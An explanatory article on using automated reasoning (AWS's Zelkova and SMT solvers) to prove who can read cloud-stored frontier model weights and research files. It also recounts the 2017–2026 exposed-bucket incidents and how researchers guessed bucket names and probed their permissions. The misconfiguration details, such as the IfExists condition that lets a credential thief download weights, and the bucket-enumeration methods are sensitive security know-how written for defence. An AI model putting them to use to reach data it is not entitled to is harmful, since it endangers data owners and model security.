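# Formally verifying who can reach frontier model weights and sensitive research

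## How cloud storage decides who can read a file

Cloud storage providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep customers' files on their own computers and answer requests for them over a network. The customer writes rules about who may read each file, and the provider's software applies those rules to every request. Companies that build frontier AI models store sensitive files this way, including model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

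As a company grows, more people add rules in more places, and it becomes hard to tell from reading them who can reach a given file. Automated reasoning, in which programs search for mathematical proofs, can settle some of these questions. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs one such program, Zelkova, many millions of times a day. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described it in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*.

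### What a lab has to protect

Model weights are stored in a small number of very large files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, puts the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 objects overview*, a single file in its main storage service can hold up to 50 terabytes, so one file might hold a whole model. Most legitimate readers of these files are machines. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for the highest level of protection, lists the work that needs direct access: training, inference (running the model to produce answers), fine-tuning, and research into the model's inner workings. Most other uses can go through an interface that never hands over the full weights.

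Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the expense of training it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the thief could then remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the danger to that of openly released weights, but potentially without any of the mitigations.

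Evaluation results are records of tests for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. More people need these results than need the weights, including outside testers and staff at government institutes. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, sorts the contents of biological safety tests by who should see them. The public can see high-level findings, and trusted experts can see detailed methods. Only the few parties who can act on specific vulnerabilities can see them, at least until the developer fixes the flaw or a set period, such as twelve months, passes. Anyone who read a leaked file of vulnerabilities would learn how to get hazardous output from a particular model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from a group of government AI institutes called the AAIMES Network, explains that published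 test questions may also end up in the training data of later models, whose test scores then predict little.

Drafts, notes and code are kept in many small files that researchers constantly edit and share. The researchers intend to publish much of this material, so it often needs to stay secret only for a while. The harm from an early leak depends on what the file contains. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies the techniques and know-how that such files can contain. Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately. A stolen training method is of little use to someone without the computers, data and engineers to apply it, but a well-equipped rival can use it in every model it builds afterwards. Some of these ideas stay valuable for only weeks, while others do for years.

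### One request, from arrival to decision

Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, is a convenient example because AWS has published both the rules S3 uses to decide who can read a file and a method for proving properties of those rules. Other providers differ in the details. S3 customers put files into named containers called buckets. Each file in a bucket, together with the data that describes it, is called an object.

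Suppose a lab keeps a model in a bucket called `lab-weights`, in objects whose names begin with `model-7/`. The machines that serve the model to users have a role called `serving`. A role is an identity with permissions that people or programs can take on temporarily. The bucket has a policy, a written list of allow and deny statements, with two entries:

- Allow the role `serving` to read any object whose name matches `lab-weights/model-7/*`.
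- Deny everyone any read from `lab-weights` unless the request comes from the lab's private network.

The star in the first entry is a wildcard and stands for any run of characters.

One of the serving machines now asks for the first file. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, AWS first checks who sent the request, although S3 can also accept some anonymous requests. AWS then gathers the facts it needs to decide. The principal is whoever makes the request, here the role `serving`. The action is reading an object, the resource is the file, and the conditions cover circumstances such as the network the request came from. Each policy statement specifies values for these four things, plus an effect, either allow or deny.

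The authorization engine, the provider's software that checks a request against the relevant policies, denies requests by default. It allows a request only if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. The order of the statements doesn't matter. In the example, the first statement matches, and the second doesn't because the machine is on the private network, so S3 returns the file.

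If a researcher on the same network requests the file under a different role, neither statement matches and the request is refused. AWS calls this an implicit deny. According to AWS (2025), it applies by default to every identity except the account's root user, which starts with full access. If someone uses the `serving` role from a hotel, both statements match, and the deny statement overrides the allow statement.

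### Where the rules sit

The policy in the example is a resource-based policy because it is attached to the resource being requested, in this case the bucket. AWS also has identity-based policies, which are attached to the user or role making the request. When the requester and the bucket are in the same AWS account, an allow in either kind of policy is enough to grant access.

An allow statement does not keep anyone else out, and this is easy to get wrong. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025) gives the example of Carlos, a user with his own bucket. The bucket's policy contains a single statement, which allows Carlos everything, and AWS describes it as specifying that only he can use the bucket. Under the rule on the same page, however, an administrator could give a second user in the account a policy that allows reads from every bucket, and that user could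 then read Carlos's files too. To make sure that only one user has access, the lab needs either a deny statement that covers everyone else or knowledge of what every identity-based policy in the account contains.

When a request comes from another account, both that account and the account that owns the bucket must allow it, as AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* explains. An outside testing firm would need both permissions to read evaluation results directly from a lab's bucket. The lab can give its permission to one person at the firm or to the firm's whole account. If it chooses the whole account, the firm decides which of its staff can read the files, because an account can pass such permissions on to its own users, according to AWS's *Policies and permissions in Amazon S3*.

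Every role has a trust policy, a resource-based policy that determines who may take on the role. Anyone who can take on the `serving` role can read the weights, even if no policy on the bucket mentions them.

A company can also set organisation-wide limits on what its accounts can do or share, which apply on top of all these policies. AWS has two kinds. Service control policies limit what the company's own users and roles may do, wherever the files are, but don't restrict outsiders. Resource control policies limit what anyone may do to the company's resources. AWS introduced them in November 2024, with S3 among the first services covered (AWS, 2024). A lab could use one to refuse every reader from outside the organisation except its testers. Neither kind grants access, so a request must be permitted by an ordinary policy and also fall within the limits.

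Resource control policies do not apply to resources in an organisation's management account, which it uses to administer its other accounts, or to certain roles that AWS services use, according to AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)*. These policies would therefore not protect weights that a lab kept in its management account.

Access control lists, which S3 had before it had policies, attach grants to individual buckets and objects. With the lists switched on, an account that uploads an object to someone else's bucket can own that object and share it with others. Since April 2023, AWS has switched the lists off in all new buckets (AWS, 2023), but older buckets may still use them. An owner can also switch them back on, and AWS's *Controlling ownership of objects and disabling ACLs for your bucket* notes that the earlier grants then take effect again. Anyone who checks only an old bucket's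 policies could miss these grants.

A file's access configuration is all the settings that together decide who may read, change or share it. When the reader is in the same account as the bucket and the older lists are off, a request is allowed, roughly, if an identity-based or resource-based policy allows it, the organisation-wide limits permit it, and no deny statement covers it.

### Testing, pattern search and proof

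The most direct way for a lab to check whether its access configuration does what it intended is to try some requests. An engineer describes a request, runs it through the policies and looks at the verdict. The verdict is exact, but it covers only that request, and there are too many possible requests to try them all. Older internet addresses (IPv4) alone take a little over four billion values, and a full list would have to combine each of them with every principal, action and file name. Backes and colleagues report that customers who tried to enumerate every possible request soon found it intractable.

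A second way is to search the text of the policies for suspicious patterns, above all a wildcard where the name of a principal should be. Such searches are easy to run and catch many mistakes, but they check how a statement is written, while access depends on how all the statements work together. A statement that allows every principal may be harmless if a condition limits it to a private network, so a search that flags every wildcard will raise false alarms. If engineers then exempt any statement that restricts the requester's internet address, the search will pass a policy that lists two address ranges that together cover the entire internet.

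The third way is to prove a statement about every possible request at once. This is done with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over strings, numbers and bits can be made true. For example, if the formula requires an even number greater than five, the solver might return six. If it requires a number greater than five and less than three, the solver reports that none exists. It can do this without trying every number, because the two requirements contradict each other. Access rules are also requirements, on names, actions and addresses, so a solver can treat a request as the unknown, as it does the number in these examples.

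Backes and colleagues give an example of two policies for a university course's storage. The first lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. The second lets everybody read everything, except that students may not read the answers. To compare them, the solver looks for a request that the first policy allows and the second refuses. No such request exists, so the first policy is no more permissive than the second.

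In the other direction, the solver searches for a request that the second policy allows and the first refuses. Many requests qualify, such as one to read the answers from a stranger with no connection to the university. Each is a counterexample, a concrete case that breaks the rule being checked. A student could probably read the answers too by sending the request without signing in, because S3 treats the sender of an unsigned request as an anonymous user and the deny statement covers only students.

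Ordinary testing might have missed this mistake. Whoever wrote the second policy would probably have checked that a student could open the exam but not the answers, and that a teaching assistant could open the answers. The policy handles all three requests as intended. The mistake concerns people the author was not thinking about. A solver covers them too, because nothing in the puzzle restricts the unknown requester to the people the author had in mind.

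A check is sound if it never reports a rule as satisfied when the modelled policies break it. Pattern searches are not sound, but Backes and colleagues designed Zelkova to be. A sound tool may still fail to reach a verdict. Zelkova returns "unknown" when a policy contains something it cannot handle or when the solver runs out of time, and a lab that wants the guarantee has to treat that answer as a failure. The solver rarely runs out of time. In a sample of one million policy questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds.

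*Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, an Amazon article for general readers on All Things Distributed, describes this approach as providing "the highest level of assurance possible" for things such as access policies. That may be fair compared with testing and pattern search, but the proof is about policies and takes the requester's identity as given. The authorization engine, and therefore the solver, treats anyone who holds the `serving` role's credentials as that role, including a thief. The bucket's policies also don't govern a copy of the file that a researcher has saved on a laptop. A lab that wants to rely on such proofs therefore has to ask what a solver can prove about who can reach a file and what else must be true for the proof to matter.

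## The history of exposed storage buckets

In 2017, security researchers found a series of S3 buckets that anyone on the internet could read. The owners' settings allowed this, so no one needed to steal a password or break in. Checking the access configuration is well suited to catching this kind of exposure, because the mistake is in the settings.

*There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (Continella, Polino and colleagues, 2018) traces the first public warning about exposed buckets to a 2011 blog post by Robin Wood. The security company Rapid7 (2018) dates its own first warning to 2013. New S3 buckets have always been private (AWS, *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*), so somebody had to choose a setting that opened them. By 2017, well-known organisations had open buckets containing data on many millions of people.

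### Four exposures from 2017

Chris Vickery, a researcher at the security company UpGuard, found several of the largest exposed buckets. He searched for keywords that organisations were likely to use in bucket names, according to CBS News. On 12 June he found a bucket called `dra-dw`, which belonged to Deep Root Analytics, a data firm working for the Republican National Committee. Anyone who entered its web address could download 1.1 terabytes of files, according to UpGuard's *The RNC Files* (2017). The files contained the names, birth dates, home addresses and predicted political views of about 198 million American voters. Another 24 terabytes in the bucket were closed to the public.

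Deep Root secured the bucket on the night of 14 June. UpGuard did not know how long it had been open, but Deep Root's founder, Alex Lundry, said the exposure began when the company updated its security settings on 1 June, about two weeks earlier, according to Channel Futures' *Faulty AWS S3 Configuration Exposes Personal Data of 198M U.S. Voters*.

An engineer at NICE Systems, a contractor for the telephone company Verizon, ran a public bucket called `verizon-sftp` that contained logs of customer support calls. Some logs included the PIN codes that Verizon used to check callers' identities. UpGuard's *Cloud Leak* (2017) estimated from a sample that as many as 14 million customers were affected, while Verizon put the number at 6 million. Vickery found the bucket on 8 June and UpGuard told Verizon on 13 June, but it stayed open until 22 June.

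The consulting firm Accenture had four public buckets, one of which held 137 gigabytes. They contained nearly 40,000 passwords in plain text and the master key to Accenture's account with AWS's key management service, according to UpGuard's *System Shock* (2017). An intruder could have used these credentials to get into systems whose own settings were correct. Vickery found the buckets on 17 September, and Accenture closed them two days later.

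On 27 September he found a bucket called `inscom`, belonging to the US Army Intelligence and Security Command. Strangers could see the names of 47 files and folders but download only three of them, because S3 has separate permissions for listing a bucket and reading its objects. UpGuard's *Black Box, Red Disk* (2017) describes one of the three as a virtual hard drive with areas marked "Top Secret". Gizmodo put the exposed data at roughly 100 gigabytes. The Army had closed the bucket by the time UpGuard published its report in late November.

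UpGuard describes the buckets in all four cases as public or unprotected, but does not say whether a policy or an access control list had opened them. The only downloads it confirms are its own. Snopes (2017) reported that Deep Root did not believe anyone had hacked its servers, and Fortune (2017) reported that Verizon told CNN no customer information had been lost or stolen.

Neither statement shows whether strangers copied the files. Anyone can read an open bucket without hacking a server, and by default S3 keeps no access log of who has. Continella and colleagues examined 13,046 buckets whose access control lists were visible to outsiders and found that the great majority had logging turned off. Without logs, an owner may be unable to tell whether anyone else found the bucket first.

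Vickery downloaded the 1.1 terabytes of voter files between 12 and 14 June. Model weights also take up terabytes, so a stranger who found them in an open bucket might need only days to copy them all.

### How many buckets were open

To measure how common exposed buckets were, Continella and colleagues had to guess bucket names, because AWS publishes no directory of them. They joined English words, dropped or doubled letters, and added endings such as ".com". They also tried combinations of three or four characters. In all, they generated 8.6 million candidate names.

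Each guess was easy to test because S3 returned one error code if the bucket did not exist, another if it existed but was closed, and a list of its files if it was open. Guessing turned up 132,686 buckets. Another 105,307 came from passive DNS data, which are records that outside companies keep of the internet names that computers look up. These records can reveal a bucket's name because the name is part of its web address. The remaining 2,468 came from links on popular websites.

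The researchers then tested permissions without opening any files. In each open bucket, they chose up to 30 files at random and requested only their headers from S3, which showed whether a stranger could read the files. To test whether strangers could upload, they tried to add a text file warning the owner about the problem.

Researchers tested 240,461 buckets between February and June 2018. Anyone could list the files in 14.2% of them, read at least some files in 11.4%, and upload files to 2.7%. These figures come from the detailed results in their paper, whose introduction gives slightly lower ones. Many of the owners probably meant their buckets to be public, since more than half of the listed files were JPEG images, which websites often load. But 249 of the readable buckets had files that looked like database dumps, and 84 had files with an extension used for cryptographic keys.

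Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) argued in *Stratosphere* that simple guessing misses many of the buckets that matter. People name buckets much as they choose passwords, with common words in predictable places, so the team adapted methods for cracking passwords. Their best program learned templates from real bucket names, such as a dictionary word followed by a file extension and a number, and filled each position with words or numbers that often appeared there. About 2% of its guesses matched a real bucket.

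After adding names from other sources, the researchers had a list of 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba. Anyone could list the files in about 173,000 of them. The paper reports this share as 13%, but 173,000 out of 2.1 million is about 8%. Of the public buckets, 10.6% contained files whose names suggested sensitive data, including 14,400 private keys and 683,000 database dumps. Like the earlier team, the researchers judged files by name without opening them, so some may have been harmless, and strangers could not necessarily read all of them. In a US defence contractor's bucket, for instance, anyone could see the names of hundreds of documents but could not read the documents themselves.

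Cable and colleagues also rebuilt the 2018 team's guessing program and found that over 99% of the existing buckets it identified had names of only three or four characters. That criticism may apply more to the rebuilt program than to the original. The 2018 paper did not give the original program's exact settings, and combinations of three or four characters accounted for less than 4% of the buckets that study found by guessing.

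Neither study shows what share of all buckets are open, because the researchers could count only buckets whose names they could guess or find elsewhere. Among buckets with leaked names, vulnerable public buckets were twice as likely as other public buckets to have a hard-to-guess name. A survey that relies on easily guessed names will therefore tend to understate the problem.

### Why the mistake was common

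A bucket's policy, the bucket's access control list or an object's own access control list could each make a file public. The 2018 scan suggests that settings often varied within a bucket, as they did at Deep Root. In about a quarter of the buckets with readable files, strangers could read some of the sampled files but not others.

Access control lists let an owner grant access to "authenticated users", which meant anyone with an AWS account, and accounts were free, according to Censys' *It’s Raining Buckets*. Owners could also misread the label as meaning only people signed in to their own organisation. In September 2017, Vickery found three buckets with this setting that held material collected for the US military, according to UpGuard's *Dark Cloud* (2017). One of them held at least 1.8 billion posts from news sites, forums and social media.

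The "authenticated users" label probably explains only a minority of exposures. Of the 13,046 buckets with visible access control lists, 1,647 granted any permissions to authenticated users. Continella and colleagues suspected that the number was low because the AWS console, the website where customers manage their settings, did not readily offer the option.

Cable and colleagues blamed much of the exposure on the number of permission settings. They counted more than 100 separate permissions at AWS and 14 at Google, while Alibaba offered three settings for a bucket. On AWS they found 636 buckets that looked private but had access control lists anyone could change, or 5% of the private AWS buckets whose lists they could see. A stranger could have granted themselves access, copied the files and restored the old list. A lab that checks only who can currently read its weights would miss this,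 so it also needs to check who can change the permissions.

The team found no such private buckets at Google or Alibaba. But simpler settings did not prevent every mistake. Among the public Alibaba buckets whose permissions the team could see, 57% let strangers add or delete files, compared with 13% at AWS. The Alibaba figure comes from only 123 buckets.

Owners also got little warning. In October 2020, Cable and colleagues set up 35 open buckets on each of the three services as bait. Strangers began sending requests within 24 hours, but AWS took four months to warn the team, and the other two providers sent no warning. Some outsiders tried to warn owners themselves by leaving messages in buckets that let them upload files. The team found 7,475 such messages in 4,769 public buckets. Nearly half of the owners apparently didn't notice and went on uploading files.

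Attackers also exploited write access to buckets. Continella and colleagues recount that in February 2018, a *Los Angeles Times* site was serving readers a script that mined cryptocurrency on their computers, because strangers could overwrite files in the site's bucket.

### What the providers changed

AWS began by emailing the owners of public buckets about the risks in July 2017. On 6 November (AWS, 2017), it released several new S3 features, including a "Public" label next to every open bucket in the console, so owners could immediately see if they had opened one by accident. AWS's *New Amazon S3 Encryption & Security Features* explains that the console also showed whether a policy, an access control list or both had opened the bucket. The label relied on automated reasoning because AWS had to work out the combined effect of the policy and the lists.

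On 15 November 2018, AWS (2018) announced S3 Block Public Access, which overrides any setting that would make a bucket public. AWS said it was meant to stop customers from opening buckets "due to a simple mistake or misunderstanding". It has four settings, two for access control lists and two for policies. In each pair, one setting rejects new public grants and the other cancels the effect of existing ones. An administrator can turn on all four for a whole account, and nobody can then undo them for a single bucket. To apply the block, S3 must determine which policies count as public, and AWS uses Zelkova to do this.

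From then on, the console turned on all four settings for each new bucket, but customers who created buckets with a program or a template did not get them automatically. AWS later made the settings the default for all new buckets and switched off access control lists in them, as its *Heads-Up* explains. It announced the change on 13 December 2022, began it on 5 April 2023 and had extended it to every region by 28 April, according to AWS (2023). Older buckets did not get the new defaults, so they could stay open. A company can now also turn on the block for all its accounts with a single policy, according to AWS.

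Microsoft made similar changes to Azure storage. In July 2020 it gave customers a setting that blocks public access to a whole storage account (Microsoft, *Choose to allow or disallow blob public access on Azure Storage accounts*, 2020). It later made blocking the default for new accounts, and Chakraborti reported in a January 2024 update to *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts* (2023) that the change had reached every region. Microsoft said existing accounts kept their old settings.

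### Whether exposures fell

The evidence from before 2023 is discouraging. Cable and colleagues grouped AWS buckets by the date of their last update and looked for those that let strangers add or delete files or change permissions. The share of buckets with these faults dipped in 2017 and 2018, around the time AWS introduced tools to detect exposed data. It was rising again within a year and grew further in 2020, despite the new block on public access. Buckets updated in the past year were on average four times as likely to have these faults as buckets updated ten years earlier.

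This does not show that the block failed, because the team measured the share of public buckets with faults, and that share could rise even if the number of public buckets fell. For example, if the block mainly stopped careful owners from making mistakes, careless owners would account for more of the buckets that remained open. The team suggests that cloud services had become easier to start using, which would have brought in less experienced customers.

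In December 2020, 12.9% of the buckets found by their rerun of the 2018 guessing method were public, compared with 14.2% in the original study. The two programs used different settings, and the original total also included buckets from other sources, so a difference this small could easily come from the differences in method.

Exposures continued, and christophetd, a cloud security blogger, compiled an admittedly incomplete list of breaches disclosed in 2021 that involved misconfigured S3 buckets. Both scans predate the 2023 defaults, so they can't be used to measure the effect of those defaults. The defaults very likely had some effect on new buckets, because an owner must now turn off a protection before making one public, but they don't protect a bucket that someone made public in 2016 and forgot.

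The year after the voter leak, the security company ReliaQuest published a count of more than 1.5 billion exposed files across several kinds of storage and file-sharing services. Only 7% of the files were in S3 buckets.

### Open storage at AI companies

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz reported that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. Its logs included secret keys and users' chats. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. The data was on a database server, so checking storage policies alone would not have found the mistake.

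An exposure in October 2026 was closer to the 2017 cases. The news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files, totaling 22.72 terabytes, in publicly accessible Azure storage belonging to 302.ai, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). 302.ai passes its customers' requests to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of the data was images, video and audio, but it also included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth.

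The files went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. Its researchers found no evidence that criminals had accessed or downloaded the files, but this is weak reassurance because outsiders cannot normally see a storage owner's access records. The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental but could not be certain how it happened. An old storage account might have kept its permissive settings, or someone might have made a newer one public. A shared link can also expose Azure storage, which is how Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of its own data.

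The exposed files included documents about research on developing large language models, although the exposure did not involve a breach of the companies whose models 302.ai offers. A lab whose researchers upload unpublished work to a service like this depends on the service's storage settings, which checks of the lab's own buckets do not cover.

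## Turning an access policy into a formula a solver can check

Zelkova, the AWS tool that Backes and colleagues described in 2018, compares two policies and reports whether the first allows any request that the second does not. It translates each policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows, then uses SMT solvers to check whether any request makes the first formula true and the second false.

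The lab from the earlier example can show the steps. It still wants its model's files to be readable only from its own private network, but an engineer has replaced the bucket's two statements with one:

- Effect: allow
- Principal: the role `serving`
- Action: `getObject`, which is AWS's name for reading a file
- Resource: `lab-weights/model-7/*`
- Condition: `StringEqualsIfExists`, `aws:SourceVpc`, `vpc-lab`

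The condition consists of an operator, the name of a field in the request and a value to compare with that field. The field `aws:SourceVpc` identifies the virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network inside AWS, that a request came through, and `vpc-lab` stands for the lab's own VPC. The statement would let a thief with the role's credentials download the model from anywhere in the world, even though it looks right.

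### The formula for a policy

The formula uses a variable for each part of a request: *p* for the principal, *a* for the action and *r* for the resource. A statement matches a request if all four of its parts do:

```
statement = (p is one of the listed principals)
            and (a is one of the listed actions)
            and (r matches one of the listed resources)
            and (every condition holds)
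```

Most policies have several statements. If A1, A2 and so on are the allow statements and D1, D2 and so on are the deny statements, the formula for the whole policy is:

```
policy = (A1 or A2 or ...) and not (D1 or D2 or ...)
```

This is the authorization engine's rule in a form a solver can use. It also covers denial by default, because a request that matches no allow statement makes the first bracket false.

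Conditions need more care, because many fields appear only in some requests. Zelkova therefore gives each field two variables, one for its value and one for whether the request contains the field at all. With the ordinary operator `StringEquals`, the lab's network condition would become:

```
vpcExists and vpc = "vpc-lab"
```

If a condition lists several values, the request has to match only one of them.

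### Wildcards and address ranges

The resource in the lab's policy ends in a star, so *r* only has to begin with `lab-weights/model-7/`. Zelkova handles most wildcards by testing whether a string begins with, ends with or contains a piece of text. These tests alone can accept a string that doesn't match the pattern if the pieces overlap. For example, `abc` begins with `ab` and ends with `bc`, but it does not match the pattern `ab*bc`, which requires two separate b's. For this pattern, Zelkova also requires that the string is not `abc`.

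The three tests don't check the order of the middle pieces, which matters in longer patterns. For example, `acbd` begins with a, contains b and c, and ends with d, but it does not match `a*b*c*d` because the c comes before the b. When a pattern has more than two stars, or contains a question mark (which stands for exactly one character), Zelkova instead uses a regular expression, a standard notation for text patterns that keeps the pieces in order.

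Policies can also restrict the internet address a request comes from. An IPv4 address is a string of 32 bits, which people usually write as four numbers from 0 to 255. The range `11.22.33.0/24` contains every address whose first 24 bits, or first three numbers, are 11.22.33. To test whether an address is in the range, Zelkova applies a bit mask, which sets the remaining bits to zero, and compares the result with the start of the range:

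```
(ip & 255.255.255.0) = 11.22.33.0
```

When its last 8 bits are set to zero, the address 11.22.33.7 becomes 11.22.33.0 and passes the check for `11.22.33.0/24`, while 11.22.34.7 becomes 11.22.34.0 and fails. The wider range `11.22.0.0/16` fixes only the first 16 bits. A solver can prove that this range includes all of the narrower one without listing any addresses, because any address that matches on the first 24 bits also matches on the first 16.

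### Writing the rule as a second policy

Policy X is at most as permissive as policy Y if Y allows every request that X allows, which means that "X implies Y" is true for every request. As with the exam policies, the solver looks for a request that makes "X and not Y" true. If none exists, Zelkova has proved that X is at most as permissive as Y. It can then swap the policies and check the other direction. Together, the two checks show whether X is less permissive than Y, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable (each policy allows something the other refuses).

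This one operation can check many different rules, because an engineer can write a rule as a policy too. Backes and colleagues call this a boundary policy. Theirs requires a university's files to be read only from the university's private network, and the lab can adapt it:

- Allow anyone to read any object if the request came through `vpc-lab`.
- Allow anyone to do anything other than read objects.

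Nobody should attach this policy to a bucket. The lab uses it only as an upper limit in the comparison, and the second statement is there so that the comparison ignores every action except reading. As a formula, the boundary is:

```
Y = (a = "getObject" and vpcExists and vpc = "vpc-lab")
    or (a is not "getObject")
```

The second statement also limits the proof to reading. A bucket policy that let strangers change the bucket's permissions would pass, so the lab needs another boundary for permission changes.

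A policy that allows nothing passes every upper limit, so the lab should also set a lower limit. It can write a policy that allows only the access the serving machines need, and check that this policy implies the real one. GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, similarly uses Zelkova to check that a new customer's policy grants the permissions it needs.

### Finding the mistake and repairing it

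The mistake in the lab's policy is in the last part of the operator's name, `IfExists`. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* explains that an operator with this ending checks the field if the request contains it, and otherwise treats the condition as true. The lab's policy therefore becomes:

```
X = p = "serving"
    and a = "getObject"
    and r begins with "lab-weights/model-7/"
    and (vpcExists implies vpc = "vpc-lab")
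```

An "implies" formula is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If the field is missing, the first part is false, so the whole condition is true.

The solver now looks for a request that satisfies X and not Y. Any request that satisfies X is a read, so to break the boundary it must either lack the network field or name a network other than `vpc-lab`. X rules out another network. It does not rule out a missing field, so the solver might return this counterexample:

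```
p = "serving"
a = "getObject"
r = "lab-weights/model-7/part-1"
vpcExists = false
```

Requests without the network field are common. According to AWS, a request contains the field only if it comes through a VPC endpoint, a connection that lets machines on a private network reach S3 without using the public internet. A request from a hotel or a thief's own computer therefore lacks it. The lab's condition would refuse someone who used an endpoint on another private network, but accept the same person over the public internet. The default block on public access would not stop that person, because the policy names a single role and so is not public.

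An engineer could easily make this mistake by copying half of an example. AWS's documentation pairs the same network condition with a second `IfExists` condition on the requester's internet address, to accept requests from either a particular address range or a particular private network. The pair works because AWS supplies the internet address except when a request comes through a VPC endpoint, so a request normally has one field or the other. Copying only the network condition removes the check on requests from the public internet.

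The engineer repairs the policy by changing the operator to `StringEquals`, which makes the last line of X `vpcExists and vpc = "vpc-lab"`, and runs the solver again. A counterexample would now need a network field that equals `vpc-lab` and is also either missing or set to a different value. No request can meet both requirements, so the repaired policy stays within the boundary for every file name that begins with `lab-weights/model-7/`. The lower-limit check also passes, because the `serving` role can still read the files through the lab's network.

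Backes and colleagues found the same kind of mistake with a different operator. In their example, a message queue's policy was meant to accept messages from one source, but it used `ForAllValues`. This prefix, meant for fields that can hold several values, requires every value in the request to match. If the request has no values for the field, none can fail to match, so the condition is true and anyone can send a message. AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* advises against using the prefix on fields that hold at most one value. Where an allow statement needs it, AWS recommends a second condition, `Null` set to `false`, which requires the field to be present. Adding that to the lab's condition would give the same formula as `StringEquals`.

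The operators treat the network field as follows:

| Operator, with the value `vpc-lab` | Request came through `vpc-lab` | Request came through another private network | Field is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `StringEquals` | true | false | false |
| `StringEqualsIfExists` | true | false | true |
| `ForAllValues:StringEquals` | true | false | true |
| `StringNotEquals` | false | true | true |

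The last row suggests a stronger repair. A deny statement with `StringNotEquals` blocks every read from outside the lab's network, including reads with no network field, and overrides any allow statement elsewhere. With the repaired allow statement alone, the thief could still get in if the `serving` role also had an identity-based policy that allowed reads from anywhere. The proof covers only the bucket's policy, and *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows that simply combining Zelkova's verdicts on separate policies can give wrong answers.

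In 2018, Zelkova would have reported that the original policy and the boundary were incomparable and that the repaired policy was less permissive, but it would not have shown the engineer the counterexample. Backes and colleagues listed returning a concrete request to the user as future work.

A later extension, described in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025), measures how far apart two policies are by counting the requests that one allows and the other refuses, rather than only checking whether any such request exists. The count may help an engineer see how much a change has loosened a policy, but it is a poor measure of danger for model weights, because letting one wrong person read every file may be far worse than letting thousands of people read a harmless one.

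### How hard the problem is

Wildcards can make policies very hard to compare. Backes and colleagues describe the problem as PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. No known method solves all such problems quickly, so a solver may run for a very long time on some policies.

Real policies are usually much easier to check, and solvers rarely return "unknown" for them. The 2018 figure of 99% within 160 milliseconds included the time to read and translate the policies.

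Part of the speed comes from running three solvers in parallel and taking the first answer. In 2018 these were Z3 and CVC4, two general-purpose solvers, and Z3Automata, Amazon's own extension of Z3. The general-purpose solvers can be erratic. Neither could determine, for example, whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No string does, because the first pattern is the second with an extra `b` required right after the `a`.

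Z3Automata was built for such cases. It converts each pattern into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one character at a time and then accepts or rejects it. Backes and colleagues counted which solver finished first on two million questions:

| Result | Z3 | CVC4 | Z3Automata |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A matching request exists | 959,543 | 39,932 | 525 |
| No matching request exists | 965,092 | 34,908 | 0 |

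When no request existed, the cause was always a contradiction between simple string requirements, which the general solvers could find quickly. Z3Automata was useful in about one in 1,900 of the other cases. That is rare, but AWS ran Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day in 2018.

By 2022, Zelkova's daily solver calls had risen from a thousand to a billion within five years. One policy question can produce several calls, because Zelkova sends it to several solvers. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* reports that Amazon uses solvers more than a billion times a day, including to check networks, code and hardware. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* attributes about a billion calls a day to cvc5, the successor to CVC4. Those calls also come from several products, including AWS's tools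 for analysing access policies.

More recently, *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* reported that, for 99.999% of the policies evaluated, Zelkova could detect in under three seconds whether the policy was public. This check is harder than an ordinary comparison because the solver has to work out whether a policy allows more than a certain number of internet addresses.

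Companies outside Amazon also use Zelkova to enforce their own rules. A security architect at the investment firm Bridgewater told AWS that Bridgewater's experts could write down their knowledge once and apply it automatically to any relevant policy. According to Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning*, customers can now use checks built on Zelkova to block a policy that violates their security standard before it takes effect.

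### Versions built outside Amazon

Zelkova's code is not public, but the 2018 paper gave enough detail for others to build their own versions. Stedi, a company whose customers store and process data on its AWS-based platform, wanted to prove that its employees could not read that data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a checker that uses Z3 to compare each role with a list of permissions. The checker labels a role "allowed" if it has all the permissions, "prohibited" if it has none, and "inconclusive" if it has only some.

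In one test, Jeon and colleagues looked for non-customer roles that could both read and write files in any bucket. They found the three they expected, along with an unexpected role for which the result was inconclusive. That role could read every file but not write any. For a lab protecting model weights, it would be as dangerous as the other three, because a thief only needs to read the weights. The lab should therefore check read access separately from write access.

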